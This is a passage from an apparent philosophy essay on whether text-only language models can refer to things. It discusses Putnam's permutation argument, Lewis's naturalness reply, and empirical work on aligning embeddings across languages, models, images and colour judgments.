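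"Felix is a cat" is still true, because "Felix" refers to the Eiffel Tower and "is a cat" applies to it. "Felix is made of iron" is still false, because the predicate no longer applies to the Eiffel Tower. The same goes for every other sentence built from these names and predicates. In general, if π is any rearrangement of all the things there are, then

*x* is an F exactly when π(*x*) is one of the π(F)s

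where the π(F)s are the things that π puts in the places of the Fs. There are as many such interpretations as there are ways to rearrange the world, and they all make the same sentences true.

Putnam also had an example that reinterprets only two words and leaves "on" alone. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, describe how it works for the sentence "A cat is on a mat":

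| Situation | "cat" refers to | "mat" refers to | The sentence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat, and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | true |
| A cat is on a mat, but no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | true |
| No cat is on a mat | things such as quarks, chosen so that no "cat" is on a "mat" | | false |

The sentence is true in exactly the same situations on this interpretation as on the ordinary one. So even if we know when a whole sentence would be true, we can't determine from that what its words refer to.

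In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam (1977) argued against "metaphysical realism", the view that a theory could pass every test we might ever apply and still be false. He took an ideal theory, one that passes every such test, and matched the things it describes one to one with pieces of the world, much as Newman did with his sets. The resulting interpretation makes the theory true and agrees with every observation. If experience supports "there is a cow in front of me", then that sentence is true on this interpretation too. Putnam concluded that the realist can't explain what makes the ordinary interpretation the right one.

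The philosopher David Lewis thought this conclusion had to be wrong, but he found a useful lesson in the argument. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) imagines a detective who introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. The name gets a referent because the detective's other words already have theirs. He could also introduce two names at once, for a couple who worked together. But he couldn't introduce every word of his language this way, because the descriptions would then contain no words with settled referents, and almost any sufficiently large world would fit them. Lewis credits Newman with having anticipated the argument.

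The same objection applies to the structuralist's answer to the charge of circularity. The equations *x* + *y* = 10 and *x* − *y* = 2 determine *x* and *y* only because "+", "−", "10" and "2" already have meanings. If those symbols were unknowns too, the equations could be about almost anything. A text-only model starts with no words whose meanings are already known.

### Natural kinds as referents

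Putnam's argument, if it worked, would apply to people as well as to language models. Since people do refer to cats, Lewis inferred that something besides the truth of sentences must limit what words refer to. He proposed that some things and classes are better candidates for reference than others because they reflect real similarities in nature. He contrasted ordinary objects with one made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. He could refer to this object by listing its parts, but it is a poor candidate. For Lewis, the right interpretation of a language is the one that best balances making its speakers' beliefs true with giving their words natural referents.

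This works well against the deviant interpretations above. All the cats but one, plus the Eiffel Tower, are not a natural class. Neither is a class of cherries or cats, depending on what is on the trees. Lewis accepts that some indeterminacy remains. He mentions Quine's suggestion that "rabbit" might refer to undetached parts of rabbits, and says these are only a little less natural than rabbits, if at all.

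But naturalness would not help with the original, symmetrical table, because tea and coffee are roughly as natural as cats and dogs. It helps only when combined with many more relations. In a large vocabulary, anyone who interprets "cat" as tea has to find equally natural interpretations for "kitten", "whiskers" and "vet" that keep the accepted sentences true, and will probably fail.

This reply is the most favorable to text-only models. Lewis says that his constraint depends on the referents and not on a speaker's causal connections to them. So a system without sensory input might have words that refer to cats just because cats are the most natural things that fit the sentences it accepts. But Lewis's method starts from a theory, a set of sentences that someone holds true, while a model's training text also contains fiction, jokes and mistakes, so someone would have to explain which sentences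 the model accepts.

Even if that can be done, the reply doesn't rescue the sufficiency thesis, because naturalness is a feature of the world and not a relation among signs. Carnap had already noticed that rearranging the elements of his own system produced other relations with the same structure, and he tried to exclude them by allowing only "founded" relations, which are natural ones that people can experience. He suggested that "founded" might count as a term of logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it can't, because a logical term should apply equally to any two relations with the same structure, while "founded" is meant to apply to one and not the other. *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection* likewise concludes that appealing to founded relations avoids Newman's problem but gives up pure structuralism.

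### Causes, and the charge of "just more theory"

A more common reply is that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word, while cherries and the Eiffel Tower don't, or not in the right way. Putnam answered that the word "causes" needs a referent as much as "cat" does. If we add a causal theory of reference to our other beliefs, we are "just adding more theory", as Abbott and Hauser quote him. A deviant interpretation can make the new sentences true too, by giving "causes" a deviant referent.

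Lewis replied that this confuses a constraint with a description of it. A rope that ties a boat to a dock keeps the boat from drifting away, however anyone interprets the words "the boat is tied to the dock" in the logbook. Likewise, the causal theorist requires that a word's referent really be its cause, not merely that the sentence "the referent is the cause" come out true.

Lewis adds that each time a philosopher explains what fixes reference, a sceptic can ask what fixes the reference of the words in the explanation. Following Michael Devitt, he thinks the explanation may be correct even if the sceptic wins every debate this way, since "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another". Lewis doesn't rely on a causal theory himself, because he thinks such theories fail in some cases, but he defends the causal theorist's right to give this answer.

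Cojocariu (2026) raises a recent version of Putnam's complaint in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, arguing that any account of how language models could be grounded is itself a description in language, and that "language can only produce concepts about grounding". That is true, but such an account may still be correct, just as a theory of digestion may correctly describe how stomachs work without digesting anything.

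Putnam's remark does apply to the idea that a text-only model could gain reference by reading about how causes fix reference. A large model's training text probably includes many philosophical discussions of this, but they only give the model more words to relate to other words. Reading about causal links does not connect the model to cats in the way that seeing cats connects a person to them. Any such connection would have to come from how the text was produced, which a later section discusses.

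### Giving up the claim to fix reference

Structuralists can also reply that they never promised to explain reference. Stine and Deitrick (2025), in *The Differential Meaning of Models*, take this approach to computer models of meaning. They assume that for such a model, the meaning of a set of symbols is the set of relationships between them, and they express this as a formula:

f(S | R, d) = { d(R[sᵢ], R[sⱼ]) : sᵢ, sⱼ ∈ S, i ≠ j }

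Here S is a set of symbols, R[sᵢ] is the model's representation of the symbol sᵢ (such as its vector), and *d* measures how far apart two representations are. The meaning is the list of these distances, or the "shape" that the symbols form, whatever coordinates the model uses. Different choices of R and *d* can give different shapes for the same text, and Stine and Deitrick treat each shape as one possible interpretation of how people use the symbols. The account does not specify what a symbol refers to, so neither Newman's nor Putnam's argument refutes it.

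Lewis had criticised an earlier theory of this kind in "General Semantics" (1970). Linguists such as Jerrold Katz and Paul Postal explained the meaning of a sentence by translating it into a notation of "semantic markers". Lewis held that an account of meaning must include truth conditions, and he objected that a person could know the translation without knowing the conditions under which the sentence is true. Similarly, someone who knows neither English nor Latin can't learn what an English sentence means from its Latin translation.

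Turning a sentence into a vector is also a kind of translation. A person could know the vector for "The cat is asleep" and its distance from every other sentence's vector, and still be unable to tell whether the sentence is true by looking at the cat.

A structuralist might answer that Lewis's own theory also consists of symbols, since someone who writes that "The cat is asleep" is true if and only if the cat is asleep has only written another sentence. But Lewis writes for readers who already understand the language he uses to state the conditions, so they know what would make the sentence true. Readers could learn this from the list of distances between sentences only if they already understood some of the sentences.

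Relations between words in a text don't settle the truth conditions of whole sentences, just as they don't settle what single words refer to. This matters because a structuralist could answer the objection with Putnam's argument that truth conditions don't settle reference either. The structuralist would concede that single words have no definite referents and claim only that whole sentences have definite truth conditions. Putnam's deviant interpretation of "A cat is on a mat" does leave the sentence true in the same situations as before. But the symmetry of the small table also lets us reinterpret "cat" as tea and "fed" as hot. "The cat was fed" then means that the tea was hot, which is true in different situations, and the counts fit both interpretations equally well.

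So this reply is consistent, but it defends only a limited kind of meaning. That meaning can include likeness, contrast and the inferences evident in a text, but not what would make a sentence true. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, since they regard reference as optional and expect other sources to enrich a model's concepts. Someone who holds the sufficiency thesis has to say that truth conditions aren't part of meaning, which is hard to believe of a sentence like "The cat is asleep".

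### When a structural correspondence gives a model content

These objections concern structure alone. A structure might still help determine what a model's internal states are about if the model uses it in the right way. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) develops this idea from theories of how brains represent things.

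The standard example is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain that contains "place cells". Each place cell is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to excite each other. The connections between the cells therefore have roughly the same structure as the rat's surroundings. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to find the shortest route to a goal before the rat moves. On this theory, the cells represent places because whether the rat reaches its goal depends on how well the connections match its surroundings.

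Williams accepts Newman's point that structural correspondences are easy to find, so he requires that a system exploit one before it counts. There are two parts to this:

- The system's processing has to be sensitive to the internal relations. A person's neurons might differ slightly in colour, and their shades might happen to match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades.
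- The match has to explain the system's success. Distances between states of a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog doesn't catch flies because of that.

There is some evidence of the first in language models. Williams describes a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, in which models answered questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" At a certain layer, the model added a vector to its internal state that changed the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector to the model's state for other countries, it often moved the output towards the right capital, such as Beijing for China and Mogadishu for Somalia, but it had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams speculates that the model computes the step from "France" to "Paris" and then applies it to "Poland". If so, the relation between the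 vectors affects what the model does, unlike the colours of neurons.

The second condition is harder to test for a text-only model because the structure of the text is so similar to the structure of the world. BERT's colour vectors partly match human colour vision, but perhaps only because they match how people use colour words, which in turn matches how colours look. If the model exploited only the match with word use, its states would represent facts about words, and the match with colours would be a side effect.

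To decide between these, we need to know what counts as success for the model. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard about it. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong if its task were to name the capital, but right if its task were to predict what people write next.

Williams determines a system's task from its history. Frogs snap at small black flying things, and the habit persisted because those things were usually flies, which nourished the frogs' ancestors. So a frog's task is to catch flies, and it fails when it swallows a pellet. The first stage of a language model's training rewards correct predictions of the next word, whether or not the sentence is true. Later training on people's ratings favours true and helpful answers. Williams concludes that the first stage gives a model the task of predicting text, and that the later training can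 give it the task of answering correctly.

Even a model that only predicts text might represent the world in order to do so. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might first work out the correct capital and then alter the answer. Williams proposes an experiment to test this. "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja", so the pattern in the text would differ from the pattern of capitals. Researchers could adjust a model's internal vectors to fit one pattern or the other better, and see which adjustment improves its performance more. If fitting the real capitals helps more, that is evidence that the model uses the match between its vectors and the world.

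Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. They identified directions in two models' internal states that corresponded to latitude and longitude, then moved the states for city names along them. Moving a city away from its true position made the models much worse at naming its country, while moving it closer helped slightly. Williams finds this suggestive but incomplete, because the researchers didn't compare the effect with that of disturbing the patterns between words. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, although both models had been trained only to predict text. He therefore thinks it is a serious possibility that text-only models represent the world, but that this hasn't been established.

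Others who determine a system's content from its history disagree about what training selects for. *The Vector Grounding Problem* is more optimistic than Williams. It requires a state to carry information about something in the world, possibly through many steps, and to have been selected for doing so during the system's history. It argues that training on people's preferences can meet this requirement, and that prediction alone may meet it in limited domains. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that prediction makes a model represent how words occur together, and that later training redirects the model towards what people believe rather than towards the world itself.

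The Kraków example supports the sceptics to some extent, because raters who hadn't heard about the move would reward "Warsaw", so their ratings follow their beliefs when those differ from the facts. But a schoolteacher who hadn't heard about it would also mark "Warsaw" as correct, and we don't conclude that her pupils' answers are about her beliefs rather than Poland. The raters want to reward true answers and usually do, much as the frog usually catches flies. The sceptics therefore need to identify some further difference between a rated model and a taught child.

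On any of these accounts, a correspondence has content because of how the system came to use it, which depends on the system's history and surroundings as well as its structure. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that relations between words are not enough for reference, but argues that a model could get reference only through them. People's dealings with the world leave patterns in what they write, and training turns these patterns into relations between vectors. Structure has an important role in this version of the component thesis, but two models with identical vectors could still differ in what their states are about, if one learned from people's descriptions of cats and the other from identical text that a random process happened to produce.

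## Evidence that separately trained systems share a structure

A vocabulary of many thousands of words probably has few automorphisms, so almost every word in it has a unique position. If two systems have roughly the same structure, a program might therefore be able to match the items in one to the items in the other without being given any matched pairs. Researchers call this unsupervised alignment. It doesn't answer Newman's objection, since the researchers choose which relation to compare, usually the distance between vectors. But once they have chosen, an experiment can settle whether the two systems match.

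### How to match two systems by distance

Suppose one program has learned distances between three words from text, and another has learned distances between three groups of photographs, A, B and C. The distances are invented.

| Words | Distance | Photographs | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 3 | A, B | 8 |
| cat, car | 9 | A, C | 3 |
| dog, car | 7 | B, C | 6 |

There are six ways to pair the words with the groups. To score a pairing, we compare each distance between two words with the distance between the groups paired with them, square the differences and add them up. Pairing "cat" with A, "dog" with C and "car" with B gives differences of 0, 1 and 1, for a score of 2. Exchanging "cat" and "dog" gives a score of 10, and the other four pairings score 26 or more. The program therefore chooses the first pairing, without any information about what the photographs show. If "cat" and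 "dog" were equally far from "car", exchanging them wouldn't change the score, and the method couldn't determine which of the two pairings was correct.

For any number of items, the program looks for the pairing π that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (X[i, j] − Y[π(i), π(j)])²

Here X[i, j] is the distance between words *i* and *j*, and Y[π(i), π(j)] is the distance between their partners. A computer can check all 3,628,800 possible pairings for ten items, but twenty items allow more than two quintillion. For a whole vocabulary, researchers usually look for a rotation instead. If two sets of vectors have the same distances, some rotation, possibly with a reflection, will lay one on top of the other.

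### Translation without a dictionary

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, used a rotation to translate words between languages without a dictionary or any translated text. For English and Spanish, the method works as follows:

1. A program similar to word2vec learns vectors for each language separately, from that language's Wikipedia.
2. A second program moves the English vectors into the Spanish space by multiplying them by a matrix W. A third, the discriminator, tries to tell the moved English vectors from real Spanish ones. The second program adjusts W until the discriminator can no longer do so reliably.
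3. Some frequent words are now each other's nearest neighbours across the two languages. The method treats these pairs as a provisional dictionary and calculates the rotation that brings them closest together. It can repeat this step with the improved matches.
4. To translate a word, the method looks for the closest vector in the other language, after a correction for "hubs", which are words that happen to be close to a great many others.

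The correction replaces the cosine similarity of two words *x* and *y* with

2 cos(x, y) − m(x) − m(y)

where m is a word's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. Suppose "cat" has a cosine similarity of 0.60 with a hub and 0.55 with *gato*, and that m is 0.60 for the hub and 0.40 for *gato*. Leaving out m("cat"), which is the same in both cases, the hub scores 1.20 − 0.60 = 0.60 and *gato* scores 1.10 − 0.40 = 0.70. So the method correctly picks *gato*.

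The method translated up to 83.3% of test words correctly between Spanish and English, about as many as methods that start from a dictionary. In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) tried the method on languages less like English. They also tested a simpler method that skips the discriminator and starts from words with the same spelling in both languages, including many names. The table gives the percentage of English words that each method translated correctly.

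| From English to | No matched pairs | Starting from identical spellings |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 |
| Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 |
| Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 |
| Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 |
| Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 |

About nine in ten runs failed completely for Finnish, Greek and Estonian, while the rest did as well as the Turkish runs. A larger Finnish collection of 1.7 billion words also scored zero. But the method did match 30% of the words between Estonian and Finnish, which are closely related.

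The last column shows that these failures don't prove a lack of shared structure. For Greek, a rotation exists that translates 43% of the words, but the method without matched pairs usually didn't find it. *Revisiting Adversarial Autoencoder for Unsupervised Word Translation* (Mohiuddin and Joty, 2019) reports that methods without a discriminator had done better on difficult language pairs, and it improves the version with one. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes how a 2018 method by Mikel Artetxe and colleagues found a match even between English and Finnish by comparing each word's sorted list of similarities to other words.

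Even so, the match between languages is only approximate. Søgaard and colleagues drew a network for the ten most frequent English nouns, linking each to its nearest neighbours, and another for their German translations. The two networks were not isomorphic. For random samples of frequent nouns in English and Spanish, the networks were isomorphic in only one case out of ten.

The early success with English and Spanish depended on similar texts and the same training method, as well as on speakers who live in much the same world and have many of the same interests. Both sets of vectors were trained on Wikipedia, which Søgaard and colleagues call a "near-parallel corpus" because its editions cover many of the same subjects. When they trained one language's vectors on parliamentary debates and the other's on medical documents, accuracy fell almost to zero. It also fell to zero when they trained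 the Spanish vectors with word2vec's other method, which predicts a word from its neighbours instead of the neighbours from the word.

### Converting one model's embeddings into another's

Newer work matches vectors for whole passages of text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a program that converts one embedding model's vectors into another's. Its training data includes no passage embedded by both models. In the main experiments, it learned from a million passages embedded by the first model and a million different ones embedded by the second.

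The program converts each vector into an intermediate space that the two models share, and from there into the target model's space. Training rewards it for four things:

- A discriminator can't tell converted vectors from real ones.
- A vector that goes into the intermediate space and back to its own model's space comes out unchanged.
- A vector converted to the other model's space and back again also comes out unchanged.
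- Passages that are similar before conversion are still similar afterwards.

To test vec2vec, Jha and colleagues converted the vector of a new passage and checked whether the closest of 8,192 vectors from the target model belonged to the same passage. It did for 82% to 100% of passages across the main pairs of text models. Three of the five models, GTE, E5 and Stella, are based on BERT, and their vectors match almost perfectly without conversion, so the results for pairs among these three are weaker evidence. Pairs of models with different origins are more informative, because their vectors match no better than chance without conversion, while vec2vec still gets 82% to 100%.

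These results also have limits. Jha and colleagues report the best of several training runs, and in a test of 15 runs between unrelated models, only three reached 80% accuracy. The program needs a lot of data. For one pair of models, it got 81% right with 50,000 vectors from the first model but only 1% with 10,000. Its training passages all came from one collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. On medical records, accuracy between unrelated models ranged from 1% to 60%, which is far above chance but much lower than in the earlier tests. With CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%.

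The experiment is good evidence that text models with different designs arrange passages in similar ways. However, the models all learned from human writing, probably much of the same writing, and developers train embedding models for similar purposes. Their agreement is therefore less surprising than agreement between models trained on entirely different texts would be.

Jha and colleagues point out that their method is a security risk. Someone who steals a database of vectors could convert them to the space of a model they have, and then use existing tools to reconstruct the text. For some pairs of models, GPT-4o judged that the reconstructions revealed some information about 80% of the emails in a sample of 50 company emails. The stolen vectors alone reveal very little, but the thief can interpret them because they can give their own model any text and see which vector it produces.

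### Matching words to pictures

Two text models could agree just because they were trained on similar text. Agreement between a text model and a model trained only on images would be more surprising. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tested for such agreement with 32 vision models and 27 language models, using the method from the example of three words and three groups of photographs.

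They started with ten categories, such as cats, dogs and airplanes. For each category, they averaged the vision model's vectors for its images and the language model's vectors for sentences about it. Then they compared the distances between categories in the two models to find the best pairing. A random pairing gets one category in ten right on average. The best results were 80% on one set of images and 100% on another, both with DINOv2, a vision model that learns from images without captions or labels. Some of the other vision models had learned from text or category labels, so they weren't independent of language.

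An approximate solution is not enough. In one comparison by Schnaus and colleagues, methods that always found the best possible pairing got every category right, while three faster methods that hardly ever found it got between 19% and 38% right.

Averaging the images in each category also helps the program, because someone has to sort the photographs into cats, dogs and so on beforehand. In a further experiment, Schnaus and colleagues removed this help by having a program group the images by similarity and then match the groups with the ten words. At best, 51.1% of the images got the right label. This is well short of what a program trained on labelled images can do, but five times the chance level.

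For sets of more than ten categories, they used two collections of 100 and picked subsets in which the distances between words agreed especially well with the distances between images. Many subsets of fewer than 40 categories then matched accurately. But they had to know the true pairing to choose the subsets, so the experiment shows that such subsets exist, not that an arbitrary set of categories is guaranteed to match well.

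In principle, more items should make matching easier, because each has more relations that could distinguish it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* reports that when Brett Roads and Bradley Love compared concepts in text with concepts in images and sounds, the true pairing stood out more clearly from others as the set of concepts grew. In Schnaus and colleagues' tests, however, accuracy fell as the sets grew. A set of 100 categories contains finer distinctions than a set of ten, and the two models may draw them differently. The best pairing is also much harder to find in a larger set. Schnaus and colleagues add that some concepts, such as freedom of speech, may have no counterpart among images, and that symmetries could leave several pairings equally good.

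The vision and language models in these tests had different inputs, but people had selected both. People photograph and write about things that interest them, and they usually put the subject in the middle of the photograph. People also chose the ten categories and gave both models examples of each. Some of the agreement may not depend on learning. Schnaus and colleagues found that mixing up the true pairs lowers the measured agreement for untrained networks too, which suggests that similar images already go with similar sentences to some extent before any training.

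### Matching colours

In a study described in an earlier section, GPT-4's similarity ratings for pairs of colours correlated closely with people's. Calculating that correlation requires assuming that GPT-4's red corresponds to people's red, its blue to their blue, and so on. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) asked whether the colours could be matched using the similarity ratings alone.

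The researchers used 93 colours and ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision, who judged how different the two colours in a pair looked on a scale from 0 to 7. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from their web colour codes. The researchers also calculated distances in two standard colour spaces: CIELAB, which the study of BERT's colour words used, and RGB, which describes each colour by its amounts of red, green and blue light.

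Their method is like the pairing method above, but it allows for uncertainty by giving each colour several possible partners, each with a weight. It searches for the weights that best preserve the distances. The researchers ran it 500 times from random starting points and kept the solution with the smallest mismatch in distances. They used the labels only afterwards, to check how many colours had the right partner.

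| Compared with people with typical vision | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

The matching rate expected by chance is 1.1%. A high correlation doesn't guarantee a match. CIELAB's correlation is nearly as high as GPT-4's, but it matches only four of 93 colours. Two systems can both represent reds as unlike blues but differ in the details that distinguish one red from another. Similarly, the ratings of people with red-green colour blindness had a correlation of 0.67 with GPT-4's, but only one colour matched.

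The result for GPT-4 also shows that these 93 colours have no important symmetry, at least in typical human vision. If they did, a structure with two groups of colours swapped would have fitted as well as the real one.

However, GPT-4 had more information than a word like "red" provides, because the colour codes describe the light itself. The codes don't explain the whole result, since the RGB distances computed directly from them matched only 5.4% of the colours. GPT-4 must have learned something else about how colours look to people, from text or from the images it also trained on. Kawakita and colleagues note that the participants and most of GPT-4's training text probably also shared a language, English, which may have helped. So the result doesn't test whether someone could find the referents of colour words from their distribution in text. BERT's colour words would probably not match,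 because they agreed with human vision much more loosely.

Other kinds of perception are harder to match, even when both sides of the comparison come from people. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* used the same method to compare how people judge materials by eye with how they describe them. The two matched by broad category but not sample by sample. If people's descriptions aren't enough to match individual samples, a model that learned only from such descriptions is unlikely to do better.

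### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed a general explanation for such matches in 2024. According to their Platonic representation hypothesis, neural networks trained on different data for different tasks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. Text and images are like those shadows, and the researchers think that larger and better models recover more of the reality that casts them.

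Huh and colleagues build their formal argument on the result that word2vec approximates a table of PMI values. Suppose the world is a series of events, each producing exactly one image and one sentence, with nothing lost in either. Two images then occur together exactly as often as the two corresponding sentences, so the PMI table for images is identical to the one for text. A model that learns either table well enough will end up with the same vectors, apart from a rotation. Huh and colleagues also give reasons why larger models should get closer to this ideal. For example, the more tasks a model does, the fewer sets of vectors work well for all of them.

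Real texts and images don't meet the condition. A photograph of a kitchen shows where every cup is, which few descriptions include, and a description may include the fact that the kettle is broken, which the photograph doesn't show. The argument is therefore a reason to expect agreement only about what both media record.

To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images with matching texts. They gave the images to vision models and the texts to language models, and compared the results in two main ways:

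- Mutual nearest neighbours: for each item, find the ten closest images and the ten closest texts, and count how many items are in both groups. If three are, the score for that item is 0.3.
- Centred kernel alignment (CKA): make a table of the similarities between all the images and another for all the texts, subtract the averages, and calculate the cosine similarity of the two tables.

Both scores rose as language models got better. Unlike the experiments above, these measures use the true pairs from the start, so they show how similar two structures are but not whether a program could match them without those pairs.

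### The Aristotelian objection

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of this rise comes from the size of the models. Larger models usually have vectors with more dimensions, and random vectors with many dimensions are nearly all at right angles to one another. Two tables of similarities then look alike even if the vectors are unrelated, because both have high values where an item is compared with itself and low values everywhere else. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 24 layers each allow 576 comparisons, and two with 40 layers each allow 1,600, so the best score tends to be higher by chance alone.

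Their solution is to find out how high the score would be without any real relationship:

1. Shuffle the texts so that they no longer go with the right images, and calculate the best score over all the layers again.
2. Repeat this many times, and find the threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
3. Convert the real score *s* to (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), or to 0 if it is below the threshold.

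If the real score is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, for example, the corrected score is only 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's quality. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in CKA with model size. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation with quality stayed at about 0.85. The random level for that measure depends on the number of neighbours and items, here 10 and 1,023, and not on the length of the vectors.

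Better models are therefore more alike in which items are close to each other, but not in how far apart those items are or in the overall arrangement. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after the discussion of relations in Aristotle's *Categories*. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since two models with the same overall arrangement would have the same neighbours, but not vice versa.

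Structuralists can still use this result, because Saussure explained the value of *redouter* by neighbours like *craindre* and not by its exact distance from every word in French. But the result makes matching without labels harder, because most of the methods above rely on distances. It may also partly explain why Schnaus and colleagues did well with ten broad categories and worse with finer ones. It applies less to vec2vec, which converts between models of the same medium.

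Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, order standards of agreement from weak to strict. They point out that the Platonic hypothesis claims the strictest kind of agreement, while its evidence, the overlap of neighbours, is near the weak end. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that without a criterion for what a model's states represent, we might mistake an accidental correlation between two models for a representation of the same reality. The paper suggests looking at how models use their states in tasks, much as Williams requires that a system exploit a structural match.

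### Whether the shared structure is the structure of reality

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that separately trained systems share much of their structure, but denies that this is the structure of fundamental reality. One of its arguments uses the example of dragons. The English word "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster", the Portuguese word is close to *serpente* and *monstro*, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents. So "dragon" has much the same position in all three systems, even though dragons don't exist and can't have caused the similarity.

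Another argument is based on an experiment of John Locke's. If you warm one hand and cool the other, then put both in the same lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. "Hot" and "cold" may therefore describe how things feel to us more than how they are, yet the words could still have similar positions in every language.

These are good arguments against reading a shared structure directly as a map of what exists, but they may address a stronger claim than Huh and colleagues need. A statistical model of reality can include the fact that people tell stories about dragons and draw them, since the stories and pictures are part of reality too. The reference to Plato suggests something more fundamental, but the argument from PMI doesn't depend on it.

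*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* offers a more modest explanation: different media have similar patterns because the people who produce them experience the world in similar ways. Even recordings that seem neutral are made for people. Cameras record the light that human eyes can see, usually from the height of a human head, and microphones record the range of frequencies that people can hear. All the data come from one planet. Training methods could add to the similarities, because many of them favor the same kinds of vector arrangement.

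The existing experiments can't separate these explanations well, because all the suggested causes are present in each one. The paper proposes building a simulated world whose structure researchers know, generating images and text from it, and varying one factor at a time. If models still agreed after researchers changed the training method or removed the human point of view, that would be evidence that the world itself causes the agreement.

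### What a match adds about reference

The same paper uses unsupervised alignment to answer Bender and Koller's octopus story. Suppose the octopus has a camera as well as access to the cable. It could calculate vectors for its pictures and search for a transformation that fits them to the islanders' words. Once it found one, it could work out what "coconut" refers to, and perhaps even produce a picture of a coconut without having seen one.

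The experiments with images make this more plausible than it would have seemed to Bender and Koller, at least for broad categories of visible things. But it works only because the octopus has a camera. Light from trees, boats and crabs affects the pictures, so the pictures are already connected to those things, and matching words to pictures extends that connection to the words. If the octopus had a second cable, used by Spanish speakers, instead of the camera, it might discover that "coconut" goes with *coco*, but it would be no closer to knowing what either word is about.

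The octopus also has to assume that its pictures and the islanders' words are about many of the same things. A program that looks for the best pairing will always find one, even between the names of ten drinks and photographs of ten animals. The octopus might realize from a poor fit that something was wrong, and a close fit between large structures is unlikely to be an accident. But the fit is evidence about reference only if words with similar meanings tend to refer to things that look alike, and the octopus can't learn that from the text alone.

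Under those assumptions, structure can reveal much about what words refer to. A few labelled examples helped GPT-3 apply direction words to a grid, and these experiments suggest that sometimes even the examples are unnecessary. That supports the recovery thesis. It also fits the component thesis, on which the relations between words narrow down which things they could be about, and a camera or an eye supplies the things. It does not support the claim that relations among signs are enough for reference. Finding out what a word refers to is also different from making it refer. The islanders were already using "coconut" to talk about coconuts before the octopus found the match, and would have continued to do so even if the octopus had never found it.

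## Whether two systems can share a meaning if every word depends on every other

Separately trained systems can be very similar in structure, but they are hardly ever identical. This is a problem for structuralism if it implies meaning holism, the view that the meaning of each word depends on its relations to all the others. The argument goes as follows:

1. A word's meaning depends on its relations to every other word in the speaker's language.
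2. No two people know exactly the same words and connect them in exactly the same way.
3. So for any word, some of the relations that determine its meaning differ between any two people.
4. So no two people mean the same by any word.

The same would apply to two versions of a model if someone trained the second on one extra book.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) describes what follows if, as some holists hold, all of a person's beliefs help determine what her words mean. Learning that the Seattle Zoo has four elephants would change the meaning of her word "elephant" and of every other word she uses. She couldn't change her mind about whether dogs are good pets, because the sentence she now rejects wouldn't mean what it meant when she accepted it. She also couldn't disagree with anyone about it, because the sentence would mean something different to each of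 them.

The step from 3 to 4 needs another premise, that any change in what determines a meaning changes the meaning. This isn't true of everything that depends on many factors. A student's final grade may depend on all her marks and still be a B after one more mark is added. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism*, the worries about communication and disagreement largely disappear if different patterns of use can produce the same meaning. *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis* notes that defenders of holism assume as often as its critics that it makes meanings unstable.

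### What Saussure has to accept

Saussure wrote that the value of each term results "solely from the simultaneous presence of the others", which sounds like the first step of the argument. He also accepted that losing *redouter* ("dread") would change the value of its neighbour *craindre* ("fear"), but it is less clear that the value of the word for "chair" would change too.

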